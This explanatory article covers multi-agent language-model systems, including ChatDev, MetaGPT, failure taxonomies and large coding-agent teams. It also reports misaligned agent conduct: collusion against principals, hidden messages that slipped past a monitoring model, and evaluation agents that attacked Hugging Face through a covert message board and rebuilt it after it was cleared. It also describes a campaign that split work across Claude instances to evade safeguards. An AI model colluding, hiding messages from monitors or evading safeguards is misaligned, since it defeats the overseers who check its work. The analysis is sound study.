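# Multi-agent software-development and negotiation systems built on language models, and their safety

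## How language models are put together into teams, and what collusion between them means

A multi-agent system built on language models is a group of AI agents that work on a task together, or deal with one another, mostly by exchanging text. Some write software. ChatDev and MetaGPT, for example, are simulated software companies whose agents play roles such as programmer and tester. In other systems the agents have different owners, as in Project Deal, an experiment with agents that bargain and trade on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that interactions between agents will come to outnumber those that involve a person. These systems can fail because their agents do not cooperate, or do harm because the agents cooperate when nobody wanted them to.

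### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, so by itself it can only produce text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that developers add to turn a model into an agent. This software gives the model some form of memory and tools, which are other programs such as a web browser or a code runner. It also runs the model in a loop in which the model writes a plan, takes an action, reads the result and plans again.

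To use a tool, the model writes a structured snippet that names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding software then runs the tool and returns the output, as Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*. An agent is a language model that has a goal, tools and memory and acts over many steps.

Much of an agent's memory is its context window, the text that the model can read at one time. As the window fills, agents may lose track of earlier instructions, and anything that has to last longer must be saved in a file or a database. So even when two agents on a team run on the same model, they work from different information if their context windows hold different text.

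### What a framework adds

A multi-agent framework is software that creates several agents, assigns their roles and passes messages between them. AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph are widely used examples. Without a framework, a developer has to write the code that determines which agent goes next, what information it gets from the previous turn, whether the team has stalled and when to stop.

Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) gives an example in which three agents compare the energy use of three AI models. An agent's role is the job its instructions give it, and the instructions here are very short. The researcher is to do research but no calculations. The coder is to answer quantitative questions by writing and running code, and only the coder has a tool for running code. A manager agent draws up a plan, assigns the work, checks a progress ledger after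 each round and replans when the team stops making progress. The developer limits the team to ten rounds, three stalls and two restarts, and leaves the manager to decide how to get from the goal to the answer.

Limiting an agent's tools restricts it more reliably than instructions do. A researcher agent may ignore an instruction not to do calculations, but it cannot run code without the tool for it. Even so, tool limits don't always block communication. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a user can define a role such as security reviewer and list the tools it may or may not use. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a teammate that runs inside the main terminal keeps its messaging tool even if the role definition forbids it.

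Team behaviour now comes from training as well as from instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many set-ups relied on elaborate prompts and predicted that this would not last. A year later, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reported that OpenAI was training models to serve as subagents, which receive one part of a task from another agent. OpenAI believes this training made its agents more likely to defer to other agents.

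The framework also sets the turn order, either by fixed rotation or by letting one agent pick the next speaker, and creates the channels between agents. A channel is any route by which one agent's output reaches another, such as a message, a ticket, a file or a public price list. *MESA* (2026), a paper on the security of such systems, uses the word more narrowly, for a one-way link between two agents. It cautions that a team's configuration determines which communications are possible, but which messages affect the final output depends on the task and on how the agents behave during the run. This also applies to channels in the broader sense.

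### Team shapes and who sees what

Researchers classify teams by who can talk to whom, but their categories differ. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) uses four from Guo and colleagues: layered, centralised, decentralised and shared message pool. *ST-EVO* (2026) uses chains, trees, stars and general graphs, and classes both MetaGPT and ChatDev as chains. Four shapes cover most of what follows, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a shop owner asks a planner, a programmer and a reviewer to add a discount-code field to the shop's checkout page, on the condition that discounts do not apply to gift cards.

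In a chain, the planner writes a specification, the programmer writes code from it and the reviewer checks the code. If the planner leaves out the owner's condition about gift cards, a setting determines whether the later agents can catch the mistake. In Microsoft's framework, each agent in a chain by default receives the previous agent's whole conversation, including its input, so the programmer and reviewer can still read the owner's request. A developer can instead pass on only the previous agent's replies, which suits jobs like translation, where earlier turns would distract. The programmer and reviewer then never see the condition, and the reviewer will approve code that follows the faulty specification.

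In a hierarchy, an orchestrator divides the task among several subagents. Here the planner is the orchestrator, and it is the only agent sure to have read the request. The programmer and the reviewer see what the planner sends them and report back to it. Reid and colleagues point out that subagents generally cannot see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides it poorly, all their work suffers. But the owner has one obvious place to look when something goes wrong.

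In a flat group, every agent reads every message. The gift-card condition stays visible to all three agents, and the programmer can answer the reviewer's objections directly. The group chat in Microsoft's framework is nearly flat. The software copies each reply to all the other agents, but an orchestrator still chooses which agent speaks next. The drawback of this openness is that the reviewer reads the programmer's case for the code before judging it. Reid and colleagues consider loosely organised groups of this kind highly susceptible to groupthink, in which agents reinforce one another's errors.

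The last shape relies on a shared record, a file, board or repository that all members of a team can read. The owner's request sits on the board, and each agent picks up work from there. In Claude Code's agent teams, a lead agent creates tasks on such a board, the teammates claim them, and a file lock stops two agents from claiming the same one. Each teammate has its own context window, so the reviewer sees that a task is complete but not how the programmer reasoned. The teammates can also write to each other directly, which makes the product a mixture of a shared record and a flat group. Because they can work on the same files, Anthropic advises users to give each teammate a different set.

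Agents can also create a shared record that nobody planned. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board inside a package manager, a system that stores and distributes software. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

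Adding agents or having them communicate more does not reliably make a better team. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that extra interaction can add redundant information and overhead, and that results depend on how the developer organises roles and information for the task.

### Whom the agents act for

The person or organisation that an agent acts for is its principal. The shop owner is the single principal of all three agents above, and all three have the same goal. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different principals, one who wants a low price and one who wants a high price. An organisation can set the instructions, tools and channels of every agent it runs, but not those of the agent on the other side of a sale. For this reason, the Australian government treats the two situations separately. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report covers teams inside one organisation,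 and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers agents deployed across organisational boundaries.

The number of principals does not determine whether agents' goals agree. A company's finance and personnel agents, each with its own targets, may compete for the same limited resources. Two self-driving cars with different owners, however, have nearly identical interests when they meet on a narrow road, because a collision would harm both far more than either could gain by pushing ahead.

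### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it by training two models on the driving conventions of different countries. One model learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other to the left, so together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Untrained versions of the model failed in only 2 of 40.

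Conflict arises when cooperation is desirable but the goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that leaves a possible improvement unused: some other outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. Warfare counts, and so does a much smaller case. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every assistant does the same, the restaurants look full and nobody can plan an evening. (Where goals are completely opposed, one side's gain is always the other's loss, and there is no cooperation to fail at.)

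Collusion is unwanted cooperation among agents that serves them or their assigned rewards at the expense of their principals or third parties. The familiar example is a cartel, in which firms agree to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues note that collusion between AI systems may differ from this example in that it can be hard to attribute intent to them, existing law may not cover the conduct, and the agents need not be rivals. Members of one team with a shared goal can also collude if they jointly pursue something their principal does not want.

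In tacit collusion, agents coordinate by watching and matching each other's actions, without an explicit agreement. Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where many stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. These algorithms were much simpler than language models. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9% in markets with competition and by 28% in markets with exactly two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take the figures as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude, and the larger effect with a single rival fits that reading. However, this collusion is inferred from prices, and there may be no message or meeting that could confirm it.

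High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until the price of a biology textbook reached $24 million. This was a malfunction rather than collusion, because it benefited neither seller.

Better models also affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with what people want. A remedy for one failure can also make another more likely. For example, a new communication channel between two agents helps them avoid getting in each other's way but also gives them a means to collude.

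### When sharing information becomes collusion

A programmer agent might tell a tester agent, "My code fails if the customer leaves the address empty." The software's owner wants messages like this, which save work and harm no one.

Suppose two agents sell the same model of used bicycle for two different people. One tells the other, "I will not go below 200 dollars." The second agent then holds its own price at 200 dollars, and the buyers pay more than they would have if the two had competed. Here too, one agent gives another a useful and truthful fact about its own position. The difference is that the buyers were relying on the sellers to act independently.

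Some settings within a single team also depend on independence. A reviewer is useful to the shop owner only if it judges the code on its merits. If the programmer and the reviewer settle on approving whatever lets both finish early, they are colluding against their own principal, even though they are on the same team and their messages may all be polite. Hammond and colleagues see a wider danger, because many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use one model to check or challenge another, and these proposals fail if the two cooperate.

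A person who reads the agents' messages will not always recognise collusion, and the text can even hide a second message. Motwani and colleagues asked models to hide information in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. Hammond and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, got its message through undetected 26% of the time.

### Does a group of well-behaved agents behave well?

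All the cases that follow raise the question of whether a group of safe agents is itself safe. Reid and colleagues argue in their 2025 report that it is not necessarily safe, and they illustrate this with an invented factory. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent trusts the figure and places rush orders for materials, and the error spreads to the agents that plan production. No agent in the example breaks a rule or pursues a goal of its own.

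Anderson claims that safe members often do not make a safe group, and some of the incidents he cites support this better than others. The clearest is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had one instance of Claude split the operation into harmless-looking parts and had other instances carry them out, so the safeguards on each instance did not detect the purpose of the whole operation. But the people in charge were malicious, so this is a case of well-behaved agents being misused. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to interpret. Agents there justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing it, which suggests that the group made its members behave worse. But OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals for these tests, and Anderson thinks the agents that found the message board were probably already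 looking for ways to cheat.

Groups can also do better than their members. When several agents vote on an answer, their mistakes may cancel out, and Sander and colleagues cite evidence that the most common answer from many runs of a small model can beat a single answer from a leading one. So the effect of a group has to be measured, ideally against the same model working alone on the same task. Developers seldom do this before release. By Anderson's count in August 2026, the only multi-agent evaluations in developers' published reports on new models were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business, and some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

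## ChatDev and MetaGPT: software companies made of role-playing agents

ChatDev and MetaGPT are open-source systems from 2023 that simulate software companies. A user types a short request, and agents with job titles turn it into a program. In the original experiments, all the agents on a team ran on the same language model and worked for the same principal, the user. The developers did not train the agents for teamwork, and no agent had a reward of its own. A reviewer differed from a programmer only in its instructions, its tools and the text in its context.

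The two systems differ mainly in how their agents communicate. ChatDev's agents talk in pairs, while MetaGPT's hand each other documents. Suppose a user asks each system for the game Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake towards food. The details of the game below are invented, but the steps are real.

### ChatDev: a chain of two-agent conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) follows the waterfall model, a traditional way of running software projects in which each phase finishes before the next begins. Its phases are design, coding and testing. Design is a single subtask, coding is split into writing and completing the code, and testing is split into a code review and a system test. These five subtasks always come in the same order, which Qian and colleagues call the chat chain.

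Only two agents take part in each subtask: an instructor, who starts and steers the conversation, and an assistant, who proposes solutions. For the Snake game, a chief executive and a chief technology officer might first agree on a graphical window and a score counter. A programmer then writes the files and fills in the parts it left blank. A reviewer reads the code and asks the programmer for changes. Finally, a tester works through the errors that appear when the program runs.

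No person takes part in these conversations. Before each one, the software gives both agents mostly the same instructions, which cover the subtask, their roles, the tools they may use, the form of their messages and when to stop. Qian and colleagues found that without such instructions, the agents swap roles, repeat instructions or send fake replies, and the work stalls. When the two agents agree, the assistant puts a marker at the start of its reply so that the software can pick out the solution. A subtask also ends after two rounds of revision that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds in total.

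Within a phase, the agents remember the whole conversation, but only the solutions pass from one phase to the next. Each later phase opens with the solutions from all earlier phases and a prompt that the developers wrote for it in advance. Suppose the two executives discussed whether the snake may pass through walls and decided against it. The programmer learns of the decision if it is in the agreed design, but never sees the reasons. Qian and colleagues designed it this way to save space in the agents' context windows and to keep each pair focused on its own subtask.

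Language models often write code that is incomplete, does not run or does not match the request. Qian and colleagues call these faults coding hallucinations and trace many of them to vague instructions. Their remedy is communicative dehallucination, in which the assistant asks for missing details before it answers. Suppose the reviewer tells the programmer that the Snake game lacks a library. The programmer briefly takes the instructor's role and asks for the exact names of the library and class it needs. It changes the code only after the reviewer answers. Each exchange settles one problem, so a program with several faults needs several rounds.

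ChatDev uses this mechanism for code completion, review and testing, but not for design, where misunderstanding the user's wishes would do the most damage. The agent also asks another agent rather than the user. Both run on the same model, so the answer may be a guess too, unless the missing detail is already in the code or in an error message.

### MetaGPT: an assembly line of documents

A standard operating procedure sets out who does what, in which order, and in what form they hand on their work. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) wrote such a procedure into their agents' prompts. They thought free conversation invites idle chatter, and their example was a product manager and an architect who exchange greetings and ask about lunch. They also compared free conversation to the game of Chinese whispers, in which a message changes a little each time someone passes it on.

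MetaGPT has five roles. The product manager receives the request for a Snake game and writes a requirements document, which covers goals, competing products, requirements and "user stories" (short statements of what a player wants to do). The architect turns this into a system design that lists the files, defines the data structures and shows which part of the program calls which. The project manager splits the design into tasks, each covering one code file. The engineer writes the files, and the quality assurance engineer writes tests for them and looks for bugs.

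All these documents go into a shared record, which Hong and colleagues call the message pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of documents its role needs, which avoids overloading it with text. The architect, for example, follows the product manager's documents but has little use for the quality assurance engineer's. An agent starts work only when every document it depends on has arrived. The agents still work in a chain, but earlier documents stay available, so the engineer can go back to the requirements without asking another agent.

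The last part is a loop of running and repairing code. In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code by reading it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore had the engineer agent write and run small tests. If a test fails, the engineer compares the code with the requirements, the design and its record of earlier attempts, then repairs the code and tries again, up to three times.

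### What the original evaluations measured

The ChatDev and MetaGPT papers each reported that their own system beat the other. Qian and colleagues assembled 1,200 software requests and used them to compare ChatDev with MetaGPT and GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes a program in one step. Every system ran on GPT-3.5 and received three scores from 0 to 1. Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, executability is the share that compile and run, and consistency measures how similar the code and the request are in meaning. The overall quality score is the product of the three, which was about 0.40 for ChatDev (0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80), 0.15 for MetaGPT and 0.14 for GPT-Engineer.

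Most of the gap comes from executability, where MetaGPT scored 0.41 and GPT-Engineer 0.36. None of the three scores measures whether a program does what the user asked. A Snake game that opens a window but ignores the arrow keys could score well on all three. Qian and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare programs in pairs. People preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's in 88% of cases, but GPT-4 did so in only 57%. ChatDev needed about 148 seconds and 23,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per program, while GPT-Engineer needed 16 seconds and 7,000 tokens.

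When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from the agents' instructions, quality fell from 0.40 to 0.22, a bigger drop than the fall to 0.31 when they removed communicative dehallucination. One reason is that a programmer agent whose role mentioned a preference for graphical interfaces built them, while one without that hint wrote command-line programs. A single agent could have received the same hint, so this result does not show that the work has to be divided among several agents.

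Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on two public sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and on 70 larger tasks of their own. With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP at the first attempt. The researchers compared the HumanEval result with the 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 alone. But when they ran GPT-4 alone, it averaged between 72% and 81%, depending on the prompt and on how they extracted the code from its replies. The run-and-repair loop contributed 4.2 points to MetaGPT's HumanEval score. Without it, the score would have been about 82%, about the same as GPT-4's best average. For short functions, the gain seems to have come from running the code and not from dividing the work among five roles.

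The roles may have helped more on larger programs. Hong and colleagues picked seven of their 70 tasks and graded how well each program worked on a scale from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs also needed fewer manual corrections, averaging 0.83 compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's, but MetaGPT used about 31,000 tokens per task, while ChatDev used about 19,000.

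In a separate test, an engineer agent working alone scored 1.0 and needed ten corrections to its code. When a product manager, an architect and a project manager joined the engineer, the team scored 4.0 with 2.5 corrections, and the cost rose only from $0.92 to $1.39. But the test covered just two tasks, and the lone engineer did not have to write requirements or a design first. A fairer comparison would have used one agent that wrote all the documents itself.

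The papers may contradict each other because they used different tasks, different measures and mostly different models, and because each team set up its competitor's system. Neither paper settles which design is better.

### What became of the two projects

ChatDev and MetaGPT are no longer mainly simulated software companies. ChatDev's developers released version 2.0 on 7 January 2026 and moved the original to a separate branch for maintenance. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* describes the new version as a no-code platform for setting up teams of agents for any kind of task.

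DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, turned it into a commercial product called MetaGPT X, or MGX. KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms* reports that MGX gained about 500,000 registered users within a month, by the company's count. DeepWisdom markets MGX's successor, Atoms, as a team for building a whole business. As of May 2026, the code of the open-source version of MetaGPT had not changed for four months, according to Beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026). Beam, a site that tracks such projects, classed it as dying.

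Researchers had meanwhile begun to reject the fixed order of work. *Think-on-Process* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), co-written by ChatDev's first author, Chen Qian, argued that a team should choose its phases to suit the task. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) used MetaGPT as the example of a fixed pipeline in a much larger comparison. It proposed LATTE, a system in which agents maintain a shared graph of subtasks. Workers can add subtasks as they discover them and claim those that are ready, while a lead agent controls changes that affect the whole graph.

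Mieczkowski and colleagues tested five kinds of five-agent team on data analysis, debugging and extending a software library, in 300 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. LATTE reached an average accuracy of 79.7%, and MetaGPT came last with 33.9%. Teams without a lead scored 73.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference from LATTE. Successful trials took MetaGPT an average of 397,000 tokens and 11.5 minutes, compared with 148,000 tokens and 3.5 minutes for LATTE.

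MetaGPT scored 75% on data analysis, 32% on debugging and only 6% on extending the library. Hong and colleagues had designed it to build small programs from scratch, whereas debugging and library work start from existing code. The study shows that this pipeline transfers badly to other work, even with much better models than those of 2023. It is weaker evidence about fixed procedures in general, because a team whose lead made a plan for the task at hand, and could not revise it later, scored 57.6%. The study also did not test a single agent for comparison, so it cannot show whether any of these teams was worth its cost.

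### Why such teams fail

Scores like these do not show what goes wrong inside a team. To find out, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied traces, which are complete records of what the agents on a team wrote and did. They covered seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Expert annotators first read 150 traces without a ready-made list of faults and built up categories from what they saw. They then refined the definitions until annotators who labelled the same traces independently reached high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce.)

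A language model used these definitions to label the full collection of 1,642 traces. Its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, somewhat lower than the experts' agreement with each other. The resulting taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The table gives each kind's share of all the failures Cemri and colleagues counted.

| Category | Kind of failure | Share of failures |
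|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
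| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification of the task (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Several of the most frequent failures, such as repeating steps, missing the point at which to stop, and reasoning one way but acting another, can also occur when an agent works alone. Failures that require a second agent, such as ignoring its input or withholding information from it, are rare in the table, perhaps partly because they are harder to see. A reader of a trace can spot a repeated step at once, but has to know what information an agent had to notice that it withheld some.

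Failures to ask for clarification, which communicative dehallucination addresses, account for 6.8% of the total. Agents openly disobey their roles even less often, but an agent can act as a reviewer without reviewing well. Cemri and colleagues describe a ChatDev chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although the program did not follow the rules of chess.

In a direct comparison, MetaGPT had far fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but about one and a half times as many verification failures. That fits their designs, since MetaGPT's documents keep its agents on topic, while ChatDev devotes whole subtasks to review and testing. But one of the published MetaGPT traces comes from a role called SimpleCoder, which is not among MetaGPT's original five roles, so the comparison may not apply to the full five-role system.

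Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev without changing its language model. They had seen the chief product officer agent end a discussion with the chief executive agent before the two had dealt with all the user's constraints, so they rewrote the roles to let only the senior agent close a conversation. They also told the checking agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task. The share of correct programs rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In another version, they turned the chain of work into a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review comment, or when the team reached a round limit. This version got 40.6% of the programs right.

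The gain supports their argument that a team's organisation causes some of its failures, but it is modest. The test set had 32 programs, so the three percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 correct programs, and even the best version failed on most of them. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already solved 89.6% of the problems, the looped version reached 91.5%.

The taxonomy also has a limited range, because Cemri and colleagues studied teams that share one workspace and usually one principal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that keep their information private and act for different principals. Three of the 14 failures don't occur in that setting, because repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations all presuppose a shared process. Other failures occur instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs.

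### Dialogue, documents and the reviewer's independence

The choice between dialogue and documents matters for safety, first because it determines what a later agent can check. In ChatDev, the reviewer sees the agreed solutions but not the discussion behind them. If the executives misread the request, the reviewer gets a design that omits any doubts they raised. MetaGPT keeps every document in the pool, so an engineer can go back to the requirements. But the product manager wrote those requirements and may also have misread what the user wanted.

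An example in the MetaGPT paper shows how later agents could repeat an earlier agent's misreading. The user asks for a program to draw pictures with, but the requirements document describes a colour meter, which displays the colour values of points on the screen. The architect designs a colour meter and, under the heading for anything unclear, writes that the requirement is clear. The engineer then writes a colour picker. The final screenshot shows a working drawing program, so Hong and colleagues may have printed documents from two different runs. Even so, the architect's document is a reasonable response to the requirements document, and an agent that read only those two would have no reason to object.

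Agents in a dialogue can ask each other questions, which they cannot do with a finished document. Documents are easier for a person to inspect, because each kind has a fixed place and a fixed form. They also leave less room for agents to make side agreements, though an agent could still put a second message in the ordinary prose of a requirements document's fields.

The reviewer in both systems is less independent than an outside auditor. It runs on the same model as the programmer, so it is likely to have the same blind spots, and it reads the code in the programmer's framing. In ChatDev, the two agents work towards consensus and stop when the code no longer changes. This can happen because the reviewer has no objections left or because it was too easily satisfied, and the result looks the same in both cases.

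Qian and colleagues' own figures suggest that the review added little. The quality score was 0.369 when they stopped the chain just before the review and 0.372 when they stopped it just after. The share of programs that ran rose from 74% to 81%, but the share without placeholder code fell from 62.5% to 57.5%, which cancelled most of the gain. The system test, which uses error messages from running the program, then raised quality to 0.395. MetaGPT's developers similarly added the run-and-repair loop after agents that only read the code had missed errors.

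Running a program provides evidence that does not depend on any agent's opinion, but an agent still chooses what to test. If MetaGPT's engineer wrongly assumes that the snake may cross its own body, it will write both the game and the test that way, and the test will pass. The printed tests for the colour picker are weak in a different way. One sets the colour to white and then checks that it is white. A more independent tester would write its tests from the user's request, before seeing the code.

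A shared model and text are enough to explain why the agents missed the same errors. They were not colluding, since they had nothing to gain from approving bad code. But a reviewer that approves code too easily by accident would offer little protection if the agents had a reason to agree or if an attacker had altered one of them.

A fixed procedure at least guarantees some check. In LATTE, the lead agent alone decides whether anyone checks a result, and it asked for verification in only 19% of trials. Mieczkowski and colleagues see this as a sensible use of effort, because the lead asked more often in long and difficult trials.

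## Large teams of coding agents in one shared codebase

ChatDev and MetaGPT fix the roles and the order of work before the user asks for anything, and they start from an empty folder. The teams of coding agents that companies ran in 2025 and 2026 usually worked on an existing program. An orchestrator looked at the job, started as many subagents as the job seemed to need, and gave each a part. Dozens or even hundreds of agents might then change the same code at once.

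These teams coordinate largely through the tools that human programmers use. A ticket describes one piece of work. An agent takes a ticket, makes its changes on a branch (a separate line of development), and saves them in steps called commits. It then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the branch into the main version of the code. If another agent has meanwhile changed the same lines, this causes a merge conflict, and someone has to decide which text stays.

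### How production teams divide the work

*Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that most engineers at OpenAI could comfortably supervise only three to five coding agents before they lost track of which one was doing what. OpenAI's Symphony instead watches a project-management board and starts an agent for every open ticket, each in its own workspace. An agent can break a large plan into a tree of tickets, and no agent starts on a ticket until the ones it depends on are finished. Agents also file new tickets when they notice a problem outside their own task. People assess these tickets and review the finished work.

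In early versions of Symphony, the agent only wrote code, while ordinary software handled steps such as running the tests. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found this too restrictive, so they now give each agent a goal and tools and let it choose the steps. On some OpenAI teams, the number of merged pull requests rose sixfold within three weeks. But agents that create their own tickets can raise this number without improving the product much.

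Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, began with agents of equal rank. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they coordinated through one shared file, where each agent claimed a task. But agents held the file's lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did only as much work as two or three. Cursor then tried a method without locks, which was more robust, but the agents chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts of the project.

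Cursor separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version in which a planner can hand part of its area to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker has its own copy of the code and no information about the other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the plan. Hundreds of agents built a web browser this way in about a week, writing more than a million lines of code, though the browser was far from polished.

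Cursor had to give up some checking to reach this speed. An integrator agent originally controlled the quality of all the work, but Cursor removed it because it became a bottleneck. The company also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project with much tighter control. Sumner used up to 64 instances of Claude at once to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into Rust, covering 535,000 lines in 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.) Scripts ran the agents in groups of four, in which one wrote code, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. ChatDev's reviewer, by contrast,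 works towards agreement with the programmer.

The agents that reviewed Bun's code still ran on the same model as the agents that wrote it. Much of the assurance came from an existing test suite outside the team, which makes about a million checks. Even so, 19 known faults got through, mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

Teams that work this independently are not yet typical. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Claude Code's agent teams remain experimental. According to Anthropic, a teammate can send the lead agent a plan for approval, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it.

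### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Cursor and OpenAI kept changing their systems, so their accounts rarely show which change affected the results. The experiments Anthropic published in August 2026 are closer to controlled comparisons. One tested whether agents find more vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) when they can talk to each other.

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that could not communicate, each assigned to a part of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the collaborating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the isolated agents found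 21 using 6.5 million.

The team found about 10 vulnerabilities per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3. But the independent agents had to search the core directories of each project, while the team could search anywhere and found about half of its vulnerabilities outside the core. If only those in the core are counted, the team found roughly 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The team's adjusted rate still includes the tokens it spent searching elsewhere, so it may understate how efficiently the team searched the core.

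Most of the team's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. The forum may have helped the team use that freedom, since the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Measuring the forum's contribution separately would require comparing the team with independent agents that were also free to search anywhere.

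The two methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common. The independent agents found nine that the team missed, although the team used four times as many tokens. An advantage of assigning every agent a place to search is that the agents also search unpromising places. Anthropic nevertheless predicts that specialised, coordinated teams will dominate. Anderson thinks coordination could matter more in a real attack than in this test, because attackers working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond.

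### Building a game with 10 to 80 agents

The parts of a larger software project depend on each other, unlike a search for vulnerabilities, where one agent's oversight does not spoil another's work. Anthropic tested agents on such a project by asking teams of 10 to 80 to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents again had their own virtual machines and a forum, along with a shared code repository, and each team worked for 12 hours. The games were all bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players.

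The teams differed more in how they worked together. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged and how much they worked on the same files. For the second measure, it averaged the proportion of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. For example, if an agent wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its code-sharing score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent that works only on its own files scores zero.

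Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the share they merged fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and left most of them unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

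A high merge rate can also hide broken work. In one case from *CooperBench* (2026), a test of pairs of coding agents, one agent rewrote a section where the other had added two functions. The merge reported no conflicts, but the functions had disappeared, and the program failed when it tried to load one of them. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses 12 tasks to study a similar fault, in which each agent's change works alone but the two fail together. The changes interfered with each other in 97% of cases, and an accurate message about the other agent's change fixed 82% of the failures. These figures do not measure how common the fault is in ordinary projects, because the tasks were designed to produce it.

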